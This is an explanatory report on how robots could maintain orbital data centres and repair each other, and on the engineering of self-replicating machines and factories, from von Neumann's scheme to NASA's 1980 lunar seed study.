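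Replacing a cartridge takes a robot one to one and a half hours. Software first moves the cartridge's work elsewhere, cuts its power and coolant, and checks that no dangerous charge remains. The robot grips the cartridge before releasing the latches, so that it can't float away, then pulls it out and inspects the empty bay. It inserts the spare and tests the connections. The spare runs trial work on a separate network before it joins the other cartridges.

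Some protection has to act faster than any robot could. A cartridge that loses its cooling heats up by about 0.4°C a second and would use up a 25°C safety margin in about a minute, so automatic circuits must turn the cartridge off within seconds.

Most of the operations in the model replace working parts because better ones have become available or the parts are due for renewal. In the design, the computing cartridges are replaced every four years and the storage every five. The table lists the computing equipment separately from the rest.

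| Yearly maintenance for one megawatt | Operations | Robot-hours | Supplies (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed and worn-out parts | 70 | 87–172 | 1.3–2.0 |
| Planned replacement of computers, storage and network parts | 260–265 | 175 | 1.6 |
| Planned replacement of power, cooling, flight-control, robot and panel parts | 63–84 | 247 | 1.3–2.4 |
| Inspection, calibration and cargo handling | not counted | 50–100 | none |
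| Lost spacecraft, fuel, fluids and packaging | not counted | none | 1.1–3.0 |
| Total | 393–419 | about 560–700 | 5.3–9.0 |

The two planned rows add up to the 323 to 349 replacements that Turyshev calls refresh operations. A robot could do about 3,500 hours of useful work a year, so the whole job would take a fifth of one robot's time. But the design has three or four robots, because different tasks need different robots and a breakdown would stop all repairs if there were only one.

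Supplies are a bigger burden. At the same rate, a one-gigawatt facility, which is a thousand times larger, would need 14 to 25 tonnes of cargo every day.

### The jobs that robots can't finish

Even a low failure rate would leave many repairs unfinished in a large data centre. Each megawatt of computing would need about 400 repair operations a year. If robots could not complete 1% of them, four problems a year would remain unsolved at one megawatt, and 4,000 at one gigawatt. Turyshev therefore wants no more than one operation in 1,000 to need outside help after the robots have made further attempts and used other tools.

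Outside help might be a visiting robotic spacecraft or, for the worst cases, astronauts. Repairs that nobody can finish have to be rarer still. The robots would carry out about 4,800 operations over 12 years, so keeping the chance of even one permanent failure to 5% would require a risk of about one in 93,000 per operation. Showing that robots are this reliable would take a very long time. Even the easier target of one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 operations in a row without a failure for 95% confidence, and a one-megawatt data centre would take seven and a half years to perform that many.

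A robot called Dextre has replaced batteries and cameras outside the International Space Station, but operators on the ground control it. Turyshev rates machinery that could repeatedly swap cartridges by itself at three or four on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, where nine means proven in use.

He also lists jobs that may need people, such as stuck connectors, bent latches, damaged wiring and leaks of unknown origin. Together with planned visits, these would take 23 to 90 hours of human work per megawatt each year. That isn't enough to justify a permanent crew for a small data centre, but one gigawatt would need between 14 and 60 technicians, even with robots doing all the routine work. An operator on the ground has even less reason to automate the last few repairs, because a visit costs far less than a rocket launch.

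### How much of the work is upgrading?

A commercial operator replaces working computers because newer ones do more with the same electricity. A system that only had to keep running could skip these replacements. In the model, planned replacement of computers, storage and network parts accounts for about two-thirds of all operations. Without it, about 133 to 154 operations a year would remain.

The saving is smaller by other measures. Robot time would fall by only about a quarter to a third, to between 384 and 519 hours, because swapping a storage module is quick and servicing a pump or a solar panel is slow. Supplies would fall from 5.3–9.0 tonnes to 3.7–7.4 tonnes. These figures are too favourable, because computers kept in service longer wear out and fail more often than the model assumes.

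Replacing failed parts therefore takes much less work than keeping up with new technology, but it still requires regular deliveries. The design keeps 21 spare cartridges in orbit, enough to cover a six-month wait for supplies with about 99% confidence. At 24 failures a year, the spares would run out after ten and a half months without a delivery. If one of the ten other spacecraft were lost, the reserve spacecraft would cover for it within a day, but it could do so only once. A replacement from Earth might take 180 days.

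Turyshev also considers an orbital data centre that gets no physical service. Software would move work away from failed parts, which would stay in place, as in Natick's cylinder. With the model's failure rate of 12% a year, 55% of the cartridges would still work after five years and 30% after ten, provided the spacecraft survived. He considers this acceptable only if few parts fail and the owner doesn't need to upgrade them. The owner could replace whole spacecraft every four years, but this would take 12.5 tonnes of new hardware a year, ten times as much as replacing the cartridges alone.

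With robots and a steady supply of parts, the same data centre could in principle run for as long as its structure lasted. The robots need parts as well. The model assumes that 10% of their 12 major units, such as sets of joints, fail each year, which comes to 1.2 failures a year. Each replacement weighs about 100 kilograms and comes from a factory on Earth.

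## Can robots repair their own bodies?

Like the repair robots in Turyshev's orbital design, robots on the ground depend on people for replacement parts. Some can change their own batteries or keep walking on a broken leg, and laboratory robots have replaced a failed module with a working one. But no robot in ordinary use can repair a worn gear or a broken wire in its own body. There seems to be no published trial in which one humanoid robot replaced another's worn joint without human help.

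### What wears out

NEO, 1X's household humanoid, can move in 75 independent ways, 44 of them in its hands, according to specifications on iFixit. Each movement depends on parts that rub, bend or carry a load.

Gear teeth wear down and the joint becomes loose, so the hand no longer ends up quite where the software sends it. Bearings fail because repeated loads crack the metal. Engineers estimate the life of a ball bearing with the formula

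L₁₀ = (C / P)³

Here L₁₀ is the number of turns, in millions, that 90% of the bearings survive, P is the load, and C is the load at which 90% survive one million turns. Doubling the load cuts the life to an eighth. A robot that often lifts heavy things will therefore wear out much sooner than one that works the same hours with lighter loads.

NEO's tendons, the cords that pull on its joints, are rated for 2 million cycles at normal load but only 100,000 at three times that load. Once they reach the limit for their load, they need replacing.

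Whenever a robot's joint moves, the wires running through it bend, and eventually they break. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. Hands are the hardest part to make durable, because they pack many small parts into little space and touch everything the robot handles. Any touch sensors sit on the surface that gets the most wear. Zhou Yong, whose company LinkerBot makes only hands, says the hand is a hundred times harder to build than the rest of the robot, Inc. Russia reports.

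Batteries wear out even if nothing moves, and they lose capacity with each charge.

### Running time and service life

UBTech's factory humanoid, the Walker S2, carries two batteries and uses them one after the other. Each lasts about two hours if the robot walks and four if it stands still, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robot swaps its own battery to work 24/7*. When one runs low, the robot goes to a rack, removes that battery with tools on its arms and plugs in a charged one. This takes about three minutes.

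Futurism's *Wild Video Shows Robot Changing Its Own Battery* reports that a battery recharges in 90 minutes. Since that is less time than the robot takes to drain the next one, one spare battery on the rack would keep a robot walking day and night. The three batteries would share about 12 charges a day. If each could take 1,000 charges, a plausible figure for lithium-ion batteries, all three would wear out in about eight months. The rack monitors their condition, but a technician replaces them.

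Other makers rely on fast charging. NEO runs for four hours and needs six minutes of charging per hour of use, so in principle it could be active for almost 22 hours a day. Agility Robotics is aiming for the next version of its warehouse robot, Digit, to work more than 20 hours a day (Ticong, 2026, *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*). Charging looks like a manageable problem, although the NEO figure is a specification and the Digit figure is a target.

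Durability is harder to judge. Makers usually give it as a number of cycles, such as grasps or bends. Xiaomi Tech's *How Xiaomi’s CyberOne Bionic Hand Achieves Full‑Palm Tactile Sensing* claims more than 150,000 grasps for the hand, and Honda's *Multi-Fingered Hand* claims more than 450,000 test cycles. The table converts such claims into days of non-stop work at one cycle every 15 seconds. A skilled worker takes about that long to load a part, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*.

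| Part | Company's figure | Non-stop work at one cycle every 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| NEO tendons, three times normal load | 100,000 cycles | 17 days |
| Xiaomi hand | 150,000 grasps | 26 days |
| Honda hand | 450,000 test cycles | 78 days |
| NEO tendons, normal load | 2,000,000 cycles | 347 days |
| Reflex wires (target) | 20,000,000 bends | 9.5 years |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because each company chooses its own test and a single grasp may load a tendon several times. Some figures are also minimums, since a part may have survived the whole test. Even so, a hand that lasted only a few months would have to be replaced several times a year.

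Less data is available from factories. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the company's humanoid robot loaded sheet-metal parts for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months at BMW's plant in South Carolina. The forearm had the most hardware failures, and Figure removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist in the next model. The company describes the failures as "minimal" but doesn't say how many there were, so outsiders can't calculate the mean time between failures.

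City News Service reports that about a dozen Kuavo humanoids in a Chinese bearing factory handled over 60,000 parts in around 1,000 hours during their first year. At their pace of 35 to 40 seconds a part, one robot would need 580 to 670 hours to handle 60,000 parts, so the 1,000 hours are probably the total for the whole group, which would be less than 100 hours per robot. Their mean time between failures has reportedly "met required standards", but the article doesn't give the number.

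AGIBOT's G2 ran for 140 hours without a break, and Agility's Digit robots have together worked more than 65,000 hours, according to IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing*. Neither figure is enough to calculate the mean time between failures (MTBF) without a count of failures. Even if the G2 had no hardware failures in its 140 hours, that would show with 95% confidence only that its MTBF is longer than about 47 hours, assuming failures occur at a constant rate.

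All of these are company figures, or press reports of them. Outsiders have checked some claims about what humanoids can do. For example, when Fortune (2025) asked BMW about Figure's "fleet" of robots, a spokesperson described a single robot doing one limited task. But no independent body seems to have published the mean time between failures or the service life of any humanoid. Makers of fixed industrial arms often quote tens of thousands of hours between failures, so motors and gears can last for years when they have enough room and a predictable job.

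### Walking on a broken leg

Engineers use "self-repair" for several different abilities, including working around damage without fixing it. For example, in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues damaged a six-legged robot and let it find a new way to walk.

Before the damage, a computer simulated millions of gaits on an intact robot and kept about 13,000, the fastest it had found for different combinations of how long each leg spends on the ground. When the real robot slowed down, it picked a promising gait from this collection, tried it and measured its speed with a camera. It then used the result to update its speed predictions for similar gaits. If a gait that relied on the middle left leg failed, for example, the robot lowered its predictions for others that relied on that leg. It stopped searching when a gait reached more than 90% of the best speed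 it still predicted for any gait in the collection.

With a damaged leg, the robot typically needed eight attempts and 66 seconds. The table gives median speeds in metres per second. Engineers designed the standard gait by hand for an undamaged robot.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait the robot found |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg half its length | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
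| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

A robot that had lost two legs could still move at about half its best speed without diagnosing the damage, which is an advantage for a machine that nobody inspects. But this is fault tolerance, not repair, because the legs stay broken. A humanoid that loses one of its two legs has far fewer ways to walk.

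In the last row, someone had crudely patched the tip of a leg, and the robot found a gait almost as fast as when it was undamaged. Robots that repair each other could use the same method to compensate for imperfect repairs.

### Materials that close a cut

Some plastics can mend a crack or a puncture. In 2001 Scott White and colleagues at the University of Illinois mixed tiny capsules of liquid into a hard epoxy, along with grains of a catalyst. A crack broke the capsules, the liquid flowed into the gap, and the catalyst hardened it. After 48 hours at room temperature, the best samples had regained 75% of their original toughness, a measure of how well a material resists cracking. But the capsules empty when they break, so there may be no liquid left to fill a second crack in the same place.

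Other materials use chemical bonds that can break and form again. In 2017 Seppe Terryn and colleagues in Brussels built soft grippers and artificial muscles from a rubber with such bonds and cut them with a blade. Heating the rubber to about 80°C loosened its bonds so the cut faces could join, and the bonds formed again as it cooled. The process took roughly a day, and the parts then worked almost as well as before. In principle such a material can heal repeatedly in the same place, but the two sides of the cut have to touch and something has to supply the heat.

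In 2025, Ethan Krings, Patrick McManigal and Eric Markvicka presented an artificial muscle from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln that detects and seals its own punctures. The muscle moves when water pressure inflates its top layer. The middle layer is plastic that melts when heated, and the bottom layer is soft silicone full of tiny droplets of liquid metal. A puncture crushes droplets together, which creates a new electrical path. A controller detects the current in this path and increases it. The path then heats up and melts the plastic above, which seals the hole. A still stronger current then breaks the path so that the muscle can detect the next puncture.

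This comes closest to self-repair in the strict sense, because the muscle detects the damage and closes it without a spare part. However, it can repair only its own layers. The pump, controller and power supply are ordinary components, and if one of them fails, the muscle can't heal. These materials also don't help much with worn metal. A gear tooth fails partly because tiny pieces of it have come off, so there is no gap to close and repair would require new metal.

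### Exchanging a dead module

If a robot can replace a whole module, it doesn't need to repair the damaged part. Replacement requires a body that can rearrange itself and a supply of spare modules, according to *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (2017).

In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built robots from identical bars called Truss Links. Each bar weighs 280 grams, contains its own motors and batteries, and can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. A magnet at each end attaches it to other bars. Six bars can form a tetrahedron (a pyramid with a triangular base), which moves by toppling over. Adding a seventh bar as a walking stick makes the robot about two-thirds faster on a gentle slope.

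In the repair experiment, the robot replaced this seventh bar. It toppled twice to get into position and picked up a spare lying nearby about three minutes into the experiment. The old bar then drew in its magnets, dropped off and rolled away down the slope. A little over six minutes into the experiment, the robot was using the spare to walk.

This required a lot of human help. People built every bar, at a cost of more than $200 in materials, and left a charged one within reach. An operator steered the robot with a keyboard and could also start short, pre-programmed movements. The robot needed a slope to pick up the bar, and the team had built that too.

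The old bar was also easy to remove because it could release itself. Truss Links are designed to let go when their batteries run low, and in this test a command triggered the same release. A bar with a jammed motor might not be able to retract its magnets, and the robot would then have to carry it or find another way to break the connection.

Building the first tetrahedron was harder than repairing one. The operator needed 37 attempts to learn the movement while the team adjusted the course, and first succeeded on the sixth try after the last adjustment. The team also simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes in which the bars moved at random. A flat shape of six bars formed in 44% of the runs, but a tetrahedron formed in none. Wyder and colleagues conclude that robots like these could "grow" even by acting randomly, given more runs and more time. The result doesn't rule that out, but it suggests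 that the chance of forming a tetrahedron in a single run is below about 0.15%.

In another test, again with people at the controls, a finished robot helped a second group of bars assemble into another robot by lifting them through a slot in a platform. This worked in three of the ten attempts made after the team's last change to the setup.

### Could one robot service another?

A humanoid with two good hands could in principle replace parts in a damaged one. A worn wrist joint illustrates the steps.

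To repair itself, a robot must first diagnose the fault. If a joint's motor draws more current than usual for the same movement, the joint probably has too much friction. If the hand always misses by the same distance, an angle sensor may have slipped. Software can collect this evidence by moving one joint at a time, and AI agents are already good at locating faults in computer systems from similar data. A wire that loses contact only when the elbow bends would be harder to find.

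Next, the second robot takes the arm apart. It supports the arm, cuts the power, removes the cover, undoes some small screws and unplugs the cables. Its fingers often block its view of the work. A human technician can feel whether a screw has entered its thread straight or a plug has clicked into place, but a robot without that sense has to rely on cameras and the force in its motors.

Fitting the new joint takes the same steps in reverse, with more ways to cause hidden damage. For example, a pinched wire may work during a test and break a month later.

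Finally, the software needs the exact alignment of the new part. If the shoulder angle is off by half a degree, a hand 60 centimetres away will be off by about 5 millimetres, which is the entire tolerance Figure's robot had for placing sheet metal at BMW. A camera can measure the error by viewing the hand in several positions, so much of this step can already be automated.

Reliability matters more than speed in such a job. Suppose it has 40 steps and a failure at any of them ruins it. If the robot gets each step right 98% of the time, the chance of completing the whole job is

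0.98⁴⁰ = 45%

At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to 96%. The Kuavo robots load parts with a success rate above 98%, and AGIBOT claims 99.9% for the G2, but both do much simpler and more repetitive work than opening a robot's wrist. A robot that notices a mistake can try again, which improves the odds considerably. A sense of touch would help most with noticing mistakes.

If robots could do such jobs, the work would take little of their time. A humanoid that needed one day of service every 100 days would occupy another robot for 1% of its working time. However, if the hands of a group of identical robots all wore out in the same month, none could repair the others.

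Manufacturers could make self-repair much easier. The Walker S2 can change its own battery because UBTech put the battery where the robot's arms can reach it, gave it a simple plug and added a green light to show when it is charged. Manufacturers could make a whole forearm detachable in a similar way. But the robot would then discard the whole forearm because of one broken wire, so it would need a larger stock of more complicated spares.

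Current humanoids are some way from repairing their own bodies. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that the Walker S2 needs a person to change its hands or tools for different tasks. UBTech is working on a hand that can do several jobs, which would avoid these changes but not enable the robot to make them itself.

### The dispute over touch

Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades and founded several robot companies, thinks humanoids are further from this kind of work than their makers claim. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect them to match human hands within decades.

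Much of Brooks's argument is about training data. Companies such as Figure and Tesla want to train robots on videos of people working, hoping that robots can learn to use their hands from enough video, as language models learned language from enough text. Brooks replies that earlier successes began with data in the right form. Speech recognition, for example, uses sound-processing methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Video doesn't capture touch, and nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay it.

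He also writes that the hand's hairless skin contains about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In an experiment by Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped and fumbled matches and took four times as long.

The experiment shows that touch matters, but she still lit the match. She had feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice, so a robot without touch might do worse. However, a repair robot in an abandoned building could take four times as long, provided it didn't break anything.

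Some robot makers accept part of Brooks's case. 1X says in *NEO's Hands* that vision alone is not enough for many tasks, especially with objects that are small, transparent or partly hidden. It has put sensors in the hand's skin that measure pressure and shear, the sideways pull when an object starts to slip. Humanoid.guide's *NEO Gets New Hands* reports that 1X aims to make 10,000 hands in 2026. If thousands of robots record readings from these sensors as they work, they will produce the kind of data that Brooks says is missing. But the sensors still capture much less than human skin does. The roboticist Ludovic Righetti told the Hindustan Times that people can easily find a single grain of sand by touch and that robots can't match this sensitivity.

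Others expect better AI to make up for much of the difference. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics company Pantograph, argues that language models can already plan long tasks, so they could chain single dexterous actions together once a robot can perform each one reliably. He expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others of its kind. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI didn't design for robots, has taught itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm. Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026), a translation of an article in The Economist, cites a measure by which language models' ability to control robots doubles every two months.

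That would be a 64-fold increase in a year, but the measure concerns software, so it doesn't imply that robots will soon handle 64 times as many repairs. Gajewski's argument also assumes reliable dexterity, which Brooks doubts. The English version, The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact*, also says that robots "still struggle to fold a bedsheet".

Recent results fall between the two positions. In a car factory, Xiaomi's system fitted self-tapping nuts for three hours and succeeded on both sides of the part 90.2% of the time. This is close to repair work, which also involves fastening parts, but failing about one time in ten is far too often for a job with 40 steps. 1X's robot NEO has screwed in a light bulb in a demonstration. Rambler's *Гуманоидный робот 1X Neo получил защищенные по IP68 руки с имитацией сухожилий* reports that some of 1X's videos show the robot working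 by itself and others show a person controlling it remotely.

Notebookcheck describes a third-party test in which the robot NEO took 67 seconds to fetch a bottle from a refrigerator a few steps away, mostly because of the door. A person was controlling the robot, so the hardware or the remote control, rather than weak AI, caused the delay.

Brooks seems to be right that touch matters and that robots learn poorly from video alone. His timetable of decades is less certain, because companies are now adding touch sensors and his essay predates a year of rapid progress in AI. Both sides have money at stake, because Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots and most of the optimists sell humanoids or invest in them. The dispute is also about hands that can do anything human hands can. Servicing one known robot, with parts designed to be easy to grip, is a much smaller task and could succeed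 earlier.

### How living bodies do it

The human body replaces about 330 billion cells a day, weighing about 80 grams in total, according to a 2021 estimate by Ron Sender and Ron Milo. Most are blood cells, and most of the rest line the gut, where wear is severe. The body replaces these cells on a schedule, before they fail, much like preventive maintenance on a machine.

The parts a living body replaces are also very small. It can replace a single cell and leave the neighbouring cells in place, so most repairs don't interrupt what the body is doing. A Truss Link robot can't replace anything lighter than a 280-gram bar.

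A living body makes its replacement parts from food instead of storing finished spares. It breaks food down into simple ingredients, including about 20 amino acids, which its cells assemble into many thousands of different proteins. The same meal can supply material for skin, muscle and blood. A robot that needs a bearing can't make one from a worn-out cable, even if the cable contains enough metal.

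In living bodies, damage often triggers its own repair. When a blood vessel tears, blood touches proteins in the vessel wall that it doesn't normally touch. Cell fragments called platelets stick to the wall and release chemicals that attract more platelets, which form a plug without any instruction from the brain. In bone, cells near a tiny crack signal other cells to remove the damaged material and lay down new bone. The Nebraska muscle is loosely similar, because the puncture creates the path that carries the heat.

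Living bodies can't repair everything either. Adult teeth don't regrow their enamel, and worn cartilage in a hip heals so poorly that surgeons often fit an artificial joint. An elephant goes through six sets of molars and may starve once the last set wears out. Most animals also die within minutes if their cells stop getting oxygen, whereas a robot can sit on a shelf without power for a year and then start again. Robots could therefore survive some interruptions in maintenance that would kill an animal.

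### Organisms make their own parts

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that this production of parts is what makes something alive. They called it autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components, which keep the network going and separate it from its surroundings. The standard example is a cell, whose proteins help build the membrane that holds them together so they can keep working.

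Driving a car doesn't produce pistons or tyres. Other machines make those, and they would work the same way without the car. Maturana and Varela called machines like the car allopoietic, because they produce something other than themselves. By this definition, every robot in this section is allopoietic, even Wyder and colleagues' robot, which takes in new bars and sheds old ones but doesn't make any.

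Maturana and Varela counted living things as machines of a particular kind, defined by how their processes fit together, whatever the material. They also rejected the idea that people could never design a living system. On their account, robots differ from animals because of how engineers build robots today, so the difference doesn't prove that machines can never maintain themselves as organisms do.

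A better argument for a lasting difference is that no humanoid could carry the factories needed to make its parts. A cell makes its parts with molecular equipment small enough to fit inside it, but a robot's motors, magnets and computer chips come from large factories with very different processes. Engineers might avoid the problem by building robots from much simpler parts. Wyder and colleagues hope to build robots from millions of microscopic modules, but their present bars are limited by the motors available in shops.

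However, if robots ran the mines and factories that made their parts, the group could renew itself even though no single robot could. Biologists might disagree about whether such a group was autopoietic, since it would have no clear boundary like a cell's membrane. But its survival would depend more on whether the factories could make every part that wore out.

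## Could machines build their own replacements?

In principle, a group of machines could build its own replacements. Von Neumann worked out how in the 1940s, and bacteria already copy themselves. But every robot that has copied itself so far started with ready-made parts, and nobody has built a factory that can copy itself from raw materials without people. For AI systems, the hardest parts to make would be computer chips.

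### How a machine can copy itself

According to an old objection, no machine can build its own replacement. To build a copy, a machine needs a complete description of itself. That description is part of the machine, so it must include a description of itself, which must include another, and so on without end.

Von Neumann avoided the regress by using one description in two ways. His design has three working parts:

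- a constructor, which reads the description of a machine and builds that machine
- a copier, which duplicates a description without acting on it
- a controller, which runs the constructor, then the copier, and gives the new machine its own copy of the description

Call the three working parts together D, and their written description φ(D). The constructor first follows φ(D) and builds a second D, which has no instructions yet. The copier then duplicates φ(D) symbol by symbol, as a clerk might photocopy a page in a language he can't read. Finally, the controller inserts the duplicate into the new machine and switches it on:

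D + φ(D) → D + φ(D) and D + φ(D)

The description doesn't need to contain a description of itself, because the copier can duplicate it without interpreting it. The new machine is also complete, so it can repeat the process.

Living cells work similarly. Ribosomes build proteins by following instructions from the cell's DNA, while other molecules copy the DNA without acting on those instructions. Von Neumann presented his scheme in lectures in 1948 and 1949, several years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

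A machine might also build its replacement without a stored description of itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981) mention a proposal by Richard Laing for a machine in two halves, each of which can examine the other and rebuild it. This could help machines that had lost their blueprints, but each half would need to inspect the inside of the other's motors and chips.

Von Neumann's answer covers the logic of self-replication but leaves out most of the engineering, such as finding ore and generating power. In his informal version, the machine floats in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks one up, checks whether its instructions call for that part, and throws it back if they don't. NASA's team pointed out that the machine doesn't have to make these parts, which are already fairly complicated. His rigorous version takes place on a grid, where blank cells turn into working parts when they receive the right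 signals.

The grid also has no wear or imprecision. Each cell is in one of exactly 29 states, so a part can't be slightly too wide. Von Neumann planned another model that included chance, but did almost no work on it before he died.

Parts vary, and errors would add up if each generation of machines used its own worn parts as patterns for the next. Engineers can prevent this by measuring against an independent standard, which they can sometimes make from only rough material. For example, if they grind three metal plates against each other in alternating pairs until every pair fits, all three must be flat. Precision therefore doesn't have to decline from one generation to the next, but a self-copying factory would have to make its measuring equipment too.

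### Copies from ready-made parts

NASA's team proposed milestones for self-replicating factories. A system would first copy itself from finished parts, then from feedstock such as metal bars, and finally from raw materials. Nearly all physical experiments so far belong to the first stage.

In the 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger made wooden blocks with hooks and put them in a tray. When they shook the tray, the separate blocks bumped into each other without linking. If they added a linked pair, it tilted its neighbours so that they hooked together in the same way. The Penroses supplied the finished blocks and the energy to move them, and the pair passed on only the way its two blocks were joined.

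In 2003 Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University built a robot that followed tracks to collect four finished pieces and join them into a working copy of itself. By 2007 the group had a robot that assembled its copy from seven pieces, and in 2010 it presented one that used simpler components. None of these robots started from raw materials. A 2020 review by Matthew Moses and Chirikjian, which covers physical replicators up to 2019, concentrates on what robots would need to do that.

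In the best-known demonstration, at Cornell University in 2005, Victor Zykov and colleagues built cubes 10 centimetres wide, each with a motor, a small computer and electromagnets. Each cube was cut diagonally into two halves that could swivel against each other. A tower of four cubes bent down, picked up new cubes from fixed spots on the table and stacked them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. The second tower helped by bending as it grew, and it could then build a third. People put the new cubes on the table, which supplied the electricity.

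The RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer began developing at the University of Bath in 2005, melts plastic filament to print roughly half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. It can't make its motors, electronics, metal rods or heated nozzle, and a person has to assemble the new printer. Bowyer's team estimated that people had built about 4,500 of the printers within two and a half years.

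Xenobots, which are clumps of living frog cells, come closest to copying themselves from loose material. In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues put swimming clumps of about 3,000 cells in a dish with tens of thousands of loose cells. The clumps pushed the loose cells into piles, and within about five days the larger piles became new swimmers. The copying usually stopped after one or two generations. An AI program then searched for better body shapes and found a C shape that gathered larger piles and kept copying for up to four generations.

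A xenobot doesn't grow new cells from food, so the scientists supplied all of them. The cells had an ordinary frog genome, as *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* explains, and most of a xenobot's abilities came from them. *Mind the matter* calls the loose cells "naive" stem cells, but each one already contained everything it needed to stay alive, stick to its neighbours and grow the hairs that xenobots swim with. Kriegman writes in *Biological Robots*, a paper with Blackiston and colleagues, that making a self-replicating robot took careful planning but came down to putting the right material into the right shape.

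Borgue and Hein note in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) that earlier self-replicating robots, including Cornell's, assembled prefabricated parts. Later projects still rely on such parts. In 2022, Amira Abdel-Rahman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described robots that could build structures and more robots from standard blocks, but people made the blocks.

Robots have helped make robots commercially for over 40 years. Freitas and Zachary reported that the Japanese company Fanuc planned to open a plant in 1980 where about 100 people would supervise robots making other robots. A plant like this automates machining and assembly but still gets its chips and metal from suppliers.

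### Why a bacterium can do it

The gut bacterium *E. coli* can live in water with only sugar and a few salts. From these it can make more than 4,000 kinds of protein, its outer membrane and a copy of its 4.6 million letters of DNA. It divides in about an hour, or in 20 minutes if its food is richer.

In a cell, ribosomes make most of the other machines. A ribosome can build any protein that the genes encode, including the 50 or so proteins in a new ribosome. Most proteins fold into shape without much help, and random motion brings them together, so the cell doesn't need an assembly line. The molecules that copy the DNA also check the copy for errors, and they leave fewer than one in a billion letters.

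No industrial machine is as versatile as a ribosome. A press that stamps steel can't grind a lens or make a transistor. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) argues that a self-replicating machine would more likely be a collection of different machines that could replicate only as a group, although people tend to picture it as a kind of bacterium.

### A factory on the Moon

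In a 1980 study, NASA designed a group of machines that would build their own replacements. A 100-tonne "seed" would land on the Moon and expand over a year into a disc 120 metres across. Five robots would melt the soil into slabs of basalt for the floor. Others would dig up more soil and feed it to a chemical plant, which would extract useful elements. Machines would cast and cut these into parts, and robots would assemble the parts under a canopy of solar cells. The seed would use about 1.7 megawatts and make 100 tonnes of its own components a year.

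Freitas and Merkle use an example to show why NASA wanted the factory to copy itself. A 100-tonne plant that only made solar cells would need 6,000 years to produce a million tonnes of them. If the plants first doubled in number every year for ten years, the resulting 1,024 plants could finish the job in about six more years.

The difficulty is closure, the share of a system's needs that it can produce itself. NASA's team proposed checking a design part by part. If the factory can't make a certain valve, the designers add a machine that makes valves. That machine may need parts the factory can't make either, in which case the designers add more machines.

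The process ends only if each addition creates few enough new gaps. If every kind of part calls for r new kinds on average, a design that starts with N kinds ends up with

N / (1 − r)

A design with 1,000 kinds of part would grow to 2,000 if r were 0.5 and to 10,000 if r were 0.9. If r were 1 or more, the number would grow without limit. Designers can lower r by using the same few screws, motors and materials everywhere.

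Industry as a whole can make the parts and machines it needs. Freitas and Merkle quote the argument that American factories must be able to produce more factories, because the existing ones came from somewhere. Critics reply that those factories include people. Freitas and Merkle answer that a system that produces all its own structure counts as self-replicating, whoever controls it. Their answer is fair for parts and materials, but it doesn't show that the factories could run without their workers.

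NASA's team often cited closure of 90 to 96%, but these figures came from earlier studies of plants that would make other products rather than copies of themselves. For its own factory, the team calculated closure by chemical element. The table shows, for three lists of materials, how much lunar soil the factory would have to process per kilogram of finished machinery to obtain every element it needed.

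| Materials in the machinery | Elements | Kilograms of soil for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's own factory design | 18 | 45 |
| Average US use of non-fuel materials, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 |
| US industry, 1972–1976 | 84 | 2,984 |

With any of these lists, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would be enough for more than 90% closure. The last few per cent would take ten to a thousand times as much soil, because some elements are very rare on the Moon. The team concluded that importing 5 to 10% of the mass from Earth might be cheaper.

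These results are weaker than they look, because having the right elements is much easier than making the right parts. Lunar soil is about 20% silicon, the main ingredient of chips, but a factory there might still be unable to make them. The study's mass budget includes a tentative 3 tonnes for making electronics. A single machine that prints the finest patterns on today's chips weighs more than 150 tonnes, which is more than the whole seed.

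### A probe that carries its own chips

Borgue and Hein set a more modest goal. Their probe would weigh less than 100 kilograms, not counting the stored parts for its copies. It would collect metal powder from one type of asteroid and an organic binder from another, mix them into a clay and print parts from it. A robot arm would assemble the parts. The probe would make 47 kilograms of each copy and bring the other 23 kilograms from Earth, including computers, sensors, wiring and solar cells. The paper rounds this to 70% closure.

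Most of the 47 kilograms is equipment for digging and printing, so the probe mainly reproduces its own factory. An ordinary probe without this equipment would weigh 25 kilograms, only 2 kilograms more than the imports for each copy. Borgue and Hein estimate that the self-replicating version would become cheaper to launch after about 17 copies, but this estimate is very sensitive to rounding. The masses above give a break-even point of about 24 probes, while exactly 70% closure gives about 12. At 75% closure, Borgue and Hein's figure falls to seven.

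In 2020 Borgue and Hein named the limited capabilities of AI as one of the main obstacles to a complete self-replicating probe. AI has improved a great deal since then, but the probe would still have to bring chips with it, because the machines that could print electronics were too heavy and complicated for it to copy.

### What the last 5% costs

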